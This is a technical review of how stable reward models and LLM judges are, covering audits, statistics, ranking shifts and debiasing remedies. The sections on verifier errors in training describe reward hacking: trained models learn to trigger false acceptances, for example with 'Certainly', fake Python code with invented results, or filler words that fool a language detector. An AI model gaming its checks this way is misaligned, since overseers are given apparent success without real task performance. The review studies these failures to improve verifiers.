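*Reward Auditor* applies ten changes to items from RM-Bench, five to the prompt and five to the answers. The table shows how many of the 26 models had a significant fall in confidence on the chat items, and the simple average of their effect sizes, calculated from the published results.

| Where | Change | Models with a significant fall | Average effect size |
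|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Quotation marks | 2 | 0.04 |
| Prompt | Spaces around punctuation | 3 | 0.03 |
| Prompt | Random username | 12 | 0.15 |
| Prompt | Random web link | 13 | 0.17 |
| Prompt | Typos | 11 | 0.14 |
| Answer | Synonyms | 20 | 0.24 |
| Answer | Longer version | 4 | 0.03 |
| Answer | Markdown version | 9 | 0.10 |
| Answer | Translation | 22 | 0.38 |
| Answer | Translation, longer and in Markdown | 11 | 0.15 |

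The text of the paper reports that 21 of 26 models failed on both sides, but its results table shows a significant fall on both sides for only 15. Another seven had a significant fall only on the answer side, and four had none on either side.

The paper concludes that changes to answers are more dangerous than changes to prompts. The average is 0.18 for answer changes and 0.11 for prompt changes, but the answer average falls to 0.09 when synonyms and translation are excluded. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the synonyms and translations kept the content the same.

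The examples in the appendix cast doubt on this. In one, the original answer describes the Danish dish flæskesteg as roast beef, although it is made from pork, and the version with synonyms drops the word "beef". The worse chat answers in RM-Bench contain deliberate factual errors, so this rewrite seems to have removed the error that made the answer worse. A good reward model should then be less confident that the other answer is better.

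Adding length caused the opposite problem. In the paper's example, the task is to find the weekday of the 23rd in a month that starts on a Monday. The original answer correctly gives Tuesday, but the longer version counts one day too many and gives Wednesday. These are single examples, and the paper doesn't report how often rewriting altered the content, so we can't tell how much of the average effect comes from such errors.

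The example sentence, which is about the longest English word, keeps its content when translated into Chinese. The version that is both translated and longer adds new claims, including that people rarely use the word in conversation.

It also isn't clear whether both answers in each pair were translated. The formal definition marks both as changed, but the appendix shows one answer for each kind of change, without indicating whether the other got the same edit. If both were in Chinese, the ranking should hold, and a fall in confidence would mean the model judges Chinese less well. But if only the better answer was in Chinese, a model could reasonably prefer the other because it was in the user's language.

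The answer-side effects were larger on the chat items of RewardBench, where the longer version significantly lowered the confidence of 20 models instead of 4. This makes the paper's conclusion more plausible, although the same doubts about the rewrites apply. The effects may have been larger because models partly used length to tell RewardBench's answers apart, and expanding both answers removed that clue.

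### The training experiment

*Reward Auditor* also tests whether the audit predicts what happens in training. The researchers chose ten reward models, five with low risk in the chat audit and five with high risk. They used each one to train two copies of a Llama 3 8B model by reinforcement learning. One copy trained on clean data, and the other trained with altered prompts and answers steered towards the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two copies' answers to 100 prompts, with instructions to ignore style, length and language.

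The higher a reward model's risk, the less often the copy trained on altered data won (rank correlation −0.881). The change in a reward model's accuracy predicted the win rate much less well, and its correlation of −0.261 could easily be due to chance.

The choice of models makes the first figure less impressive than it looks. If all five high-risk models did worse than all five low-risk ones, but the order within each group was random, the correlation would still average about −0.76. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reward models at the two extremes differ, but weak evidence that the effect size can rank models in between.

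The comparison with accuracy is also uneven, because the researchers picked the models for their differences in confidence. Accuracy might have predicted better if they had picked five models with large accuracy changes and five with small ones. The accuracy figures also look doubtful. The paper reports that adding spaces around punctuation raised SOLAR-10.7B's accuracy by 57 points, but Wu and colleagues found that the same kind of edit, applied to prompts and answers, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points in ten other models.

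Despite these limits, this test is more direct than those in most audits because it uses the audited reward models in training. A stronger version would include reward models from across the whole range of risk, with several copies trained with each.

### Many tests and false discoveries

Ten changes tested on 26 models make 260 tests. At a 5% threshold, about 13 would look significant even if no change had any effect. The chat results contain 107 significant falls, far more than chance would explain. The code results contain 16, which is close to 13. But six of those 16 have p-values below 0.001, and chance would produce only about one such result in every four audits of this size. All six involve translation, so that effect is probably real. The other ten deserve little weight individually.

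The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the share of false alarms among the results an auditor declares significant. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at or below αk/L, where α is the share of false alarms the auditor will accept. It then declares the results with the k smallest p-values significant. With ten tests and α = 0.05, a result needs a p-value of 0.005 or less to pass alone, but if five results have p-values of 0.025 or less, all five pass.

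*Reward Auditor* adds a weight for each test, which estimates how likely it is that the change has no effect. The threshold becomes αk/(L × weight), so it is looser for a test in a group with many real effects. The paper defines its significance marks by the p-value alone, so it's unclear whether the published marks include this correction. The marks also don't closely follow effect size, since one Skywork model's effect of 0.19 on the chat items has no mark, while Qwen3-8B's effect of 0.11 has one. A single mark near the threshold isn't strong evidence for or against an effect.

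When an audit has only a few main claims, it makes sense to limit the chance of even one false alarm. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with Holm's method when they tested whether the loss on each of their four tasks exceeded 0.02. The smallest of the four p-values must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, the third below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure.

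Their p-values were 0.0008 for coherence, 0.0076 for factuality, 0.0416 for preference and 0.1055 for relevance. The preference result would have been significant as a single test, but as the third smallest of the four p-values it needed to be below 0.025. For the 87 individual combinations of judge and task, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate and treated the 68 significant results as exploratory.

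### Resampling items and grouping related models

The usual way to calculate an interval for a flip rate is the bootstrap. The auditor draws items at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and recalculates the flip rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the interval.

Each draw has to keep all of an item's verdicts together. In the 4,800-call design described earlier, each pair of answers receives 24 calls. Resampling individual calls would count 200 pairs as 4,800 independent pieces of evidence and make the interval much too narrow.

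Items from the same source create the same problem on a smaller scale. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their analysis by drawing whole sources, such as all the summaries of one document. No interval widened by more than 0.002, so shared sources made almost no difference there. An auditor can't assume this but can check it without making new calls.

Grouping the judges by vendor made a much larger difference, and it is why two of the four tasks no longer clearly exceeded the threshold. This is partly because there were only eight vendors, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from the usual 2.0 standard errors to about 2.4. Adding three models from new vendors to such a study would narrow the interval considerably, while adding three more Qwen models would do little.

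### The smallest effect an audit can detect

A result that isn't significant may mean that a change has no effect or that the audit was too small to detect one. The minimum detectable effect helps distinguish between these possibilities. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it is about 2.8 standard errors.

Llama 3.3 70B, for example, lost 0.015 on JudgeSense's preference task, with an interval from −0.038 to 0. That implies a standard error of about 0.01 and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.027, nearly twice the observed loss. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 36 of their 87 results were smaller than the minimum detectable effect for that result. These included 13 of the 20 preference results but no coherence results.

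They call such results uninformative, which is a little too strong, because at least 17 of the 36 are also among the 68 they declared significant. Those results provide some evidence of an effect, but a new study of the same size would have a good chance of not detecting it.

The same caution applies to reward models that pass an audit. RM-Bench has 129 chat prompts. With one pair per prompt, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.22. Most of the average effects in the table above are smaller, so the four models without a significant fall may have had effects too small to detect with 129 pairs.

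For judges that compare answers, Feng and colleagues derive a bound that an auditor can use before making any calls. It gives a wording component large enough for the audit to detect 95% of the time, whatever the judge's verdict probabilities are. When the true effect is small, this value shrinks in proportion to the number of repeats, but only with the square root of the number of items or wordings. Applied to the 4,800-call design and some alternatives, the bound gives these values:

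| Pairs of answers | Wordings | Repeats | Total calls | Wording component it will detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 2 | 4,800 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 4,800 | 0.041 |
| 200 | 6 | 4 | 9,600 | 0.027 |
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 15,360 | 0.023 |

The original design isn't guaranteed to detect a wording component of 0.054, the value for Qwen at temperature zero. Using half as many pairs and twice as many repeats would guarantee detection with the same number of calls. These are worst-case figures, and a judge that rarely contradicts itself needs far fewer repeats.

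The bound covers only chance differences between calls on the chosen items and wordings, so it doesn't reflect that using fewer pairs makes the result less representative of other questions. The auditor can run a small pilot to see how often identical calls agree, and should spend the budget on more items if they nearly always agree or on more repeats if they often disagree.

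## What unstable verdicts do to rankings, selected answers and trained models

The same rate of flipped verdicts can be harmless in one setting and serious in another, depending on how the verdicts are used. A leaderboard averages a flipped verdict with hundreds of others, but a best-of-N system may discard the right answer because of it, and a training run rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Flips that cancel and flips that add up

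Suppose a judge compares each of two systems against the same baseline on 500 prompts. System A wins 260 comparisons and system B wins 250. The developer then rewords the judge's instruction, and 40 verdicts flip for each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 260 wins (52.0%) | 250 wins (50.0%) |
| Each system gains 20 wins and loses 20 | 260 wins (52.0%) | 250 wins (50.0%) |
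| A gains 14 and loses 26; B gains 26 and loses 14 | 248 wins (49.6%) | 262 wins (52.4%) |

The flip rate is 8% in both reworded cases, but only the lopsided flips change the ranking. Such lopsided flips could arise if B writes longer answers and the new wording puts more weight on detail.

Random flips seldom cancel exactly. If each flip is equally likely to favor either system, the change in the gap between them has a standard deviation of √80, or about 9 wins. A's lead of 10 wins would then reverse about 11% of the time. With 5,000 prompts and the same percentages, the lead grows to 100 wins and the standard deviation only to 28, so a reversal happens about 0.02% of the time. Adding prompts doesn't correct the lopsided shift, which grows in proportion to the number of prompts and would still put B ahead.

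Cancellation explains why Yorke's default instruction gave nearly the same overall score in each run while a fifth of the outcomes changed.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings of the same items agree. Take every possible pair of items, count the pairs that both orderings put the same way round (C) and the pairs they put opposite ways round (D), and calculate

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

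Tau is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for fully reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if 8 are reversed, tau is 37/45 − 8/45, or 0.64. A swap between first and second place changes tau as much as one between ninth and tenth, and tau doesn't reflect how close the scores were.

### Rerunning a judge and replacing it

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) collected one answer per prompt from each of ten models. Four judges then compared each answer with a baseline answer ten times at temperature zero. From one run to the next, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark with 805 prompts. On the same two benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% and 0.24%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2% and 9.7%.

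Overall scores hardly moved between runs. No judge changed its top model, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Lower down, models with nearly equal scores did swap places. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and Gemini reversed their expected order in 4 of 10 runs. On Arena-Hard, the set of models in Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

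The choice of prompts added more uncertainty to the leaderboard than variation between reruns did. When Ayyagari resampled the Arena-Hard prompts, 6 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models in Gemini's ranking were too close to separate with 95% confidence. The number would have been the same if the judge had given identical verdicts on every rerun.

Replacing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning it.

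| Rankings compared | Tau on Arena-Hard | Tau on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, two runs (average for each judge) | 0.90 to 0.98 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | – |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | – |

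The ranges of 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard and 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval come from changing the judge model, not from rewording its instruction. They also exaggerate the difference between the benchmarks, because Sonnet 4.6 didn't finish AlpacaEval. Among the three judges that completed both, the Arena-Hard range is 0.64 to 0.87. A length limit also cut off some of the longer Arena-Hard answers, about 13% by Ayyagari's count, and the judges may have penalised this differently.

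Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether more verdicts would bring a judge's ranking closer to people's. Five judges compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 contests that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on. The rank correlation (tau) between each judge's ranking and the voters' was 0.89 for Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for two larger Claude models, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna.

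On 23 pairs of systems where the voters had a clear preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reproduced that preference reliably on 22 pairs with 25 verdicts per pair. Luna failed to reproduce it reliably on 16 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher on average than the voters did, and collecting more verdicts would not remove this bias.

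The voters' preferences don't measure correctness, and Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so this result may be a poor guide to the model's ability. Han and Kim also found that, with only nine systems, randomly placed disagreements could have produced each of the tau values. The evidence of systematic bias comes from the scores broken down by provider.

### Rankings under a reworded instruction

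There is less evidence about how rankings change when only the judge's instruction changes. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models an original instruction and four paraphrases for each of a range of tasks. Annotators rated the instructions as largely the same task, at 76 out of 100 on average. The researchers measured agreement between the verdicts with Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts. It averaged 0.40 across the five wordings in the paper's main table (the text gives 0.24), compared with 0.89 across five runs with an unchanged instruction.

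Subasic and colleagues report that the paraphrases sometimes reversed the order of the models on the more objective tasks, although verdicts agreed better there than on open-ended questions. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.47 for checking answers against a reference and 0.28 for MT-Bench. The number of flipped verdicts is evidently a poor guide to whether the order will change, because that also depends on how strongly the flips favor one model and how close the models were beforehand.

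*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a small example of such a shift. The study scored five memory systems for AI agents with three judge prompts, taken from the projects behind three of those systems. Switching from MAGMA's prompt to Nemori's raised all five scores, but by different amounts. MAGMA rose from 0.670 to 0.741 and Nemori from 0.602 to 0.781, so the top two changed places, with each ranking first under its own project's prompt.

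The other three systems kept their places, so tau between the two rankings is 0.8. The study reasonably describes the order as highly consistent, but someone choosing the best system would pick a different one under each prompt. The prompts were written separately, so they may differ in meaning as well as wording.

### Why best-of-N picks become fragile

Best-of-N keeps only the top-ranked answer, so flips can't cancel out as they can in an average. That answer's lead over the runner-up also tends to shrink as N grows.

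If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best two of N answers is 1.13 standard deviations at N = 2, 0.73 at N = 4, 0.54 at N = 10 and 0.39 at N = 50. The gap shrinks because some of the extra answers score near the top. The chance that the best two are within 0.2 standard deviations of each other rises from 11% at N = 2 to 37% at N = 50. A rewording that shifts scores by 0.2 standard deviations relative to each other will therefore change the selected answer far more often at N = 50, where the third and fourth answers are also close behind.

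If two answers score alike because they are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is selected. But a bias, such as a bonus for lists, can raise a weaker answer's score to about that of a better one, and a changed pick may then select the weaker answer. Generating more answers also gives a weak answer with the favoured style more chances to appear.

### RMGAP: same ranking, three wordings

*RMGAP* measures how often rewording a prompt changes the ranking of four answers. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in style, such as in formality, length and technicality. A model then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. In one example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop suits a long, casual one.

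Each prompt then received two paraphrases, which had to change the syntax and vocabulary but keep the preference. The researchers discarded paraphrases that another model scored below 0.70 for similarity to the original, and people inspected a random 20% of the data.

Ranking consistency is the share of cases in which all three wordings put the four answers in the same order. There are 24 possible orders, and even swapping the last two answers counts as a failure, although a best-of-4 system would still pick the same answer. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the suitable answer beats an unsuitable one, and best-of-4 accuracy is the share of cases in which the suitable answer ranks first.

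The study tested 24 model configurations, and the median consistency was about 47%. The highest was 60.4%. This selection shows how far consistency and accuracy diverged:

| Model and scoring method | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four answers together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
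| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of replying yes | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ranks all four together | 58.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, scores each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

A model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, because it would always rank the four answers in the same order. Since each answer is the right choice for one prompt in four, the model would also have a pairwise accuracy of exactly 50% and a best-of-4 accuracy of 25%. Two models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate scoring layer, came fairly close to this pattern, with accuracy of about 55% and consistency of 56% and 59%.

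The opposite combination, good accuracy with poor consistency, can occur when a model usually recognises the suitable answer but orders the other three differently each time. When ranking all four together, the program also shuffled the answers before each call, so changes caused by position count as changes caused by wording. Without a repeat baseline, we can't tell how much the paraphrases contributed to a consistency of 16% or 1.6%.

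The reward models are easier to interpret because they score each answer alone and give nearly the same score each time. Seven of the eight kept the full order in 49% to 60% of cases. The eighth kept it in only 0.6%, close to what random orders would give, possibly because of a fault in how it ran. Even for the other seven, some paraphrases may have changed the preference the prompt was meant to express.

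### Random and systematic errors in training

In many reinforcement learning methods, a model writes several answers to one question and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a checker rejects correct answers at a rate FN and accepts wrong ones at a rate FP. A correct answer then earns, on average, this much more reward than a wrong one:

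J = (1 − FN) − FP

With a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of zero, J is 0.8. Correct answers still receive more reward on average than incorrect ones, so the model learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal.

An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the question or answer other than correctness, such as a format that a model may learn to produce or avoid. Suppose a checker rejects every answer containing a particular marker but judges all other answers correctly. J is 0 for answers with the marker, because right and wrong answers both earn nothing, and 1 for the rest. The model can earn more by dropping the marker, and it then learns from accurate verdicts. If a checker instead accepts every answer containing a certain word, J is also 0 for those answers, but they all earn the full reward. Training then pushes the model towards using the word,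 and once it does, it earns nothing extra for getting the answer right.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors by deliberately adding them to an exact checker. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for up to 500 steps. For the format errors, one checker rejected correct answers that contained the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula, and another rejected correct answers that lacked it.

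The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 new sums after training. Before training, the share was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers with the marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
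| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the marker led to rejection, the models first stopped using it and then learned addition. Egashira and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct answers delays learning but has little effect on final performance. That fits Qwen better than OLMo, which was still 9 points behind after training with the checker that required the marker, and 13.5 points behind after training with random rejections of half the correct answers.

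Rejections can also change how a model writes. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that fooled the language detector.

Wrongful acceptances did more damage when the model could learn to trigger them. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models began their answers with the word but mostly kept their correct reasoning, so accuracy stalled. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy collapsed. The outcome depended on whether the behaviour that came with the word helped or hindered the sums, and on how common it was at the start of training.

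A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it led to worse results, probably because the model learned to overshoot or undershoot.

### How far this generalises

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and broadly found that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. This damage can occur even when no errors are deliberately planted. In one study they cite, a judge tended to accept answers that opened like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

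The review suggests that wrongful rejections do more harm than the arithmetic experiment indicated. One model scored 51.8 when trained with a rule-based checker's natural errors and 54.5 when the researchers repaired them. Another scored 20.4 with format-dependent rejections and 31.2 with a correction for the errors. Training also tolerates random errors only up to a point. With 40% of rewards flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, close to its 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

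These conclusions rest on narrow evidence. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also took their distinction between random and systematic errors from a single controlled study, by Egashira and colleagues.

### What training runs have tested

Training runs have shown that models adapt to the format a checker rewards. Some learned to add a box to their answers to pass Math-Verify. In another experiment, a model trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers, so much of the gain came from a style of writing that the reward model scored highly. The ten-model experiment in *Reward Auditor* also linked reward models' sensitivity to altered text with worse training results, at least when comparing the best and worst reward models.

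We can only infer how most of the instability in this report's earlier tests affects rankings, selected answers and trained models. JudgeSense and *RMGAP* measured verdicts on fixed answers, and *RMGAP* leaves the effect on training to future work. A judge's random changes between identical calls should act like random errors and mostly slow learning. The effect of its sensitivity to the wording of its instruction is harder to predict. A training run normally keeps one wording throughout, so any errors that wording causes will recur on every similar answer, and the harm depends on whether the model can learn to produce such answers.

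Fixed answers are also limited because a model's answers change as it improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That comparison was outside training, so it isn't known how quickly a verifier's error rate would change during a training run.

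## Making verdicts more stable

Any remedy for unstable verdicts makes the verifier less sensitive to some feature of the text, and that feature may also indicate quality. Developers can apply remedies while training a verifier, to the internals of a trained one, or in the software around it.

### Training a reward model on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They used HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers from open-ended conversations, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each answer. For a prompt x, an answer y with rating s, and a paraphrase ỹ, the training loss is

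(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term penalises a wrong score. The second penalises a gap between the two versions, and α, which was 10 in the main experiments, sets the size of that penalty. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained another model with the paraphrases as ordinary extra data:

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)²

Suppose the rating is 3, and a model scores the original 4 and the paraphrase 2. The loss with the gap penalty is 1 + 10 × 4 = 41, and the loss with the paraphrase as extra data is 1 + 1 = 2. If the model scores both versions 4, the first loss drops to 1 and the second stays at 2. The gap penalty therefore penalises disagreement between the versions much more than a shared error, while extra data penalises each error separately.

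The table shows ranking accuracy on the original RewardBench items and on the altered items in reWordBench.

| Category | Training | Original items | Altered items | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| Chat | Extra data | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| Chat | Gap penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| Chat Hard | Extra data | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
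| Chat Hard | Gap penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| Reasoning | Extra data | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| Reasoning | Gap penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| Safety | Extra data | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| Safety | Gap penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |

The gap penalty gave the smallest drop in every category, but partly by lowering accuracy on the original items. In Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points because accuracy rose by 4.3 points on altered items and fell by 3.1 points on original ones. In Safety, the model became less accurate on both kinds of item, so the smaller drop is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, but it has no explicit code or mathematics examples either, and Reasoning improved.

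The penalty did little to reduce the drop on paraphrased items outside Chat and Safety. The drop fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points in Chat, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 in Chat Hard, and it rose from 4.9 to 5.5 in Reasoning. In Chat Hard and Reasoning, most of the benefit came on other changes, which the model had never seen in training. Some paraphrases of subtle or technical answers may have lost whatever made one answer better, which no training method could recover.

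Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the answers because paraphrasing the prompts worked less well in early tests. The method requires paraphrasing every training answer and doing a new training run.

The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, either as the final output or as examples for further training. In the most favourable setting, a judge preferred the results from the model with the gap penalty to those from the standard model in 59% of comparisons. This gain is modest, and the judge was the same Llama model that had written the paraphrases.

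### How to read a gain on hard comparisons

Most other remedies for reward models target style, and their developers usually test them on RM-Bench. In this benchmark, style favours the better answer in easy comparisons, neither answer in normal ones and the worse answer in hard ones. If a remedy reduces the bonus a model gives for style, accuracy should therefore fall on easy comparisons, rise on hard ones and stay the same on normal ones. Removing the bonus entirely would make accuracy equal across all three.

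A fall in normal accuracy is more worrying than a fall in easy accuracy, because it suggests that the remedy has weakened the model's ability to judge content. If hard accuracy rises well above normal accuracy, the remedy has overcorrected, and the model now scores plainer answers higher for their style.

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six remedies explained in the next two sections. The studies used different models, so small differences between rows mean little.

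| Remedy | Reward models tested | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | Six based on Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Causal correction | GRM-Gemma2-2B and FsfairX | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Fixed length penalty | The same two | −4.4 | +0.7 | +7.7 |
| Length regression | The same two | −23.0 | −1.4 | +25.8 |
| Reweighted data, 3 targets | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Reweighted data, 15 targets | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |

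### Editing a trained reward model

Sun and colleagues' method, SteerRM, uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable things, such as the asterisks around bold text.

Sun and colleagues ran 500 answers through each reward model, with and without Markdown, and selected the ten features whose activity increased most strongly and consistently with Markdown. When the reward model scores a new answer, their software sets those ten features to zero and rebuilds the internal state from the rest, without changing the model's weights.

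SteerRM raised hard accuracy for all six models, by 3.4 to 10.3 points, but Tulu-3-8B still reached only 44.2%. The method needs no retraining but requires an existing autoencoder for the model's family. It also leaves other style preferences in place unless the developer prepares new pairs for them. In one test with such pairs, it restored the accuracy that a Skywork model had lost when wrong answers became more polite.

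Gains in hard accuracy can be misleading. Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder version, directly subtracting the average difference between the internal states for Markdown and plain text. The Skywork model's hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but its normal accuracy fell from 74.9% to 54.0%, close to guessing, because the subtraction had removed information about content as well as format.

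Features selected for one model can also harm another. When Sun and colleagues applied Skywork's ten features to Tulu, hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, but normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4%.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* identifies individual neurons whose activity tracks an answer's length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text or word overlap with the question. It then holds each of these neurons at its median value, so that they no longer respond to differences between answers.

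This correction barely changed the results, though the paper emphasises that it avoids the usual trade-off between easy and hard comparisons. Hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other. The simplest alternative in the study, subtracting 0.001 from the score for every character, raised hard accuracy far more and also raised normal accuracy slightly. A more complex correction estimates the score that an answer's length alone would predict and subtracts it. This overcorrected, leaving FsfairX with 80.1% on hard comparisons and 59.6% on easy ones.

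Whether the causal correction or the length penalty is better for training depends partly on whether the AlpacaEval judge was right to prefer longer answers. The researchers had the reward models label preference data, which they used to train language models. With labels from GRM, a Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 47.5% to 50.1% with the causal correction and fell to 40.2% with the length penalty, which made its answers 28% shorter. After AlpacaEval's adjustment for length, the win rate was higher with the length penalty, at 44.5% against 41.9% with the causal correction.

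*BiasReducer* edits only the final step of a reward model, which multiplies the internal state by a list of weights, w, to produce the score. Liu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to recognise seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery. For each attribute, they found a direction C in the internal state that varies with it, and reduced the weights along that direction:

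w′ = w − λ(w·C / C·C)C

Suppose the internal state has only two components, the weights are (2, 1), and length lies along the first component, so C is (1, 0). With λ = 0.5 the new weights are (1, 1). With λ = 1 they are (0, 1), so the first component no longer affects the score. If that component also reflects how thorough an answer is, the edit removes that information too.

To limit such damage, Liu and colleagues allowed an edit to lower accuracy on held-out preference data by at most 2 points. For each new dataset, the software selects, without using the preference labels, up to four attributes that strongly affect the scores. Across five reward models, average hard accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, or from 46.0% to 56.6% if all four domains count equally. Agreement with users on Arena-StyleConflict rose from 32.8% to 50.8%.

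These benchmarks can't show what the edits removed. Every vote in Arena-StyleConflict went to the shorter answer, so a model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. The 2-point limit also led to a weaker edit for GRM-8B than a developer would have chosen from hard accuracy alone. A single edit with λ = 1 raised hard accuracy by 22.8 points, compared with 9.2 for the strength chosen under the limit.

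Liu and colleagues trained two small language models, each once with the original version of a reward model and once with the edited version, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers out of 10. With the edited version, Qwen3-4B gave better answers (4.53 against 4.29) that were also shorter (285 words against 331). Llama-3.2-3B's answers were also shorter, with no change in quality.

### Reweighting the training data

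In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues kept the same training data but changed how much each of its 74,508 preference pairs counted. They first trained a reward model normally and sampled many slightly different versions of its weights. If the versions that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on hard comparisons. Susceptibility measures this relationship using the covariance between the loss on the training pair and the loss on the hard comparisons.

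The researchers then calculated weights for the training pairs that should make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on normal and hard ones, and retrained it. Most weights stayed fairly close to 1. About 5% were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

On chat, retraining removed almost all of the effect of style. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to about 66% on easy comparisons and rose from 29.9% to about 66% on hard ones. On code, neither figure changed by more than 0.3 points.

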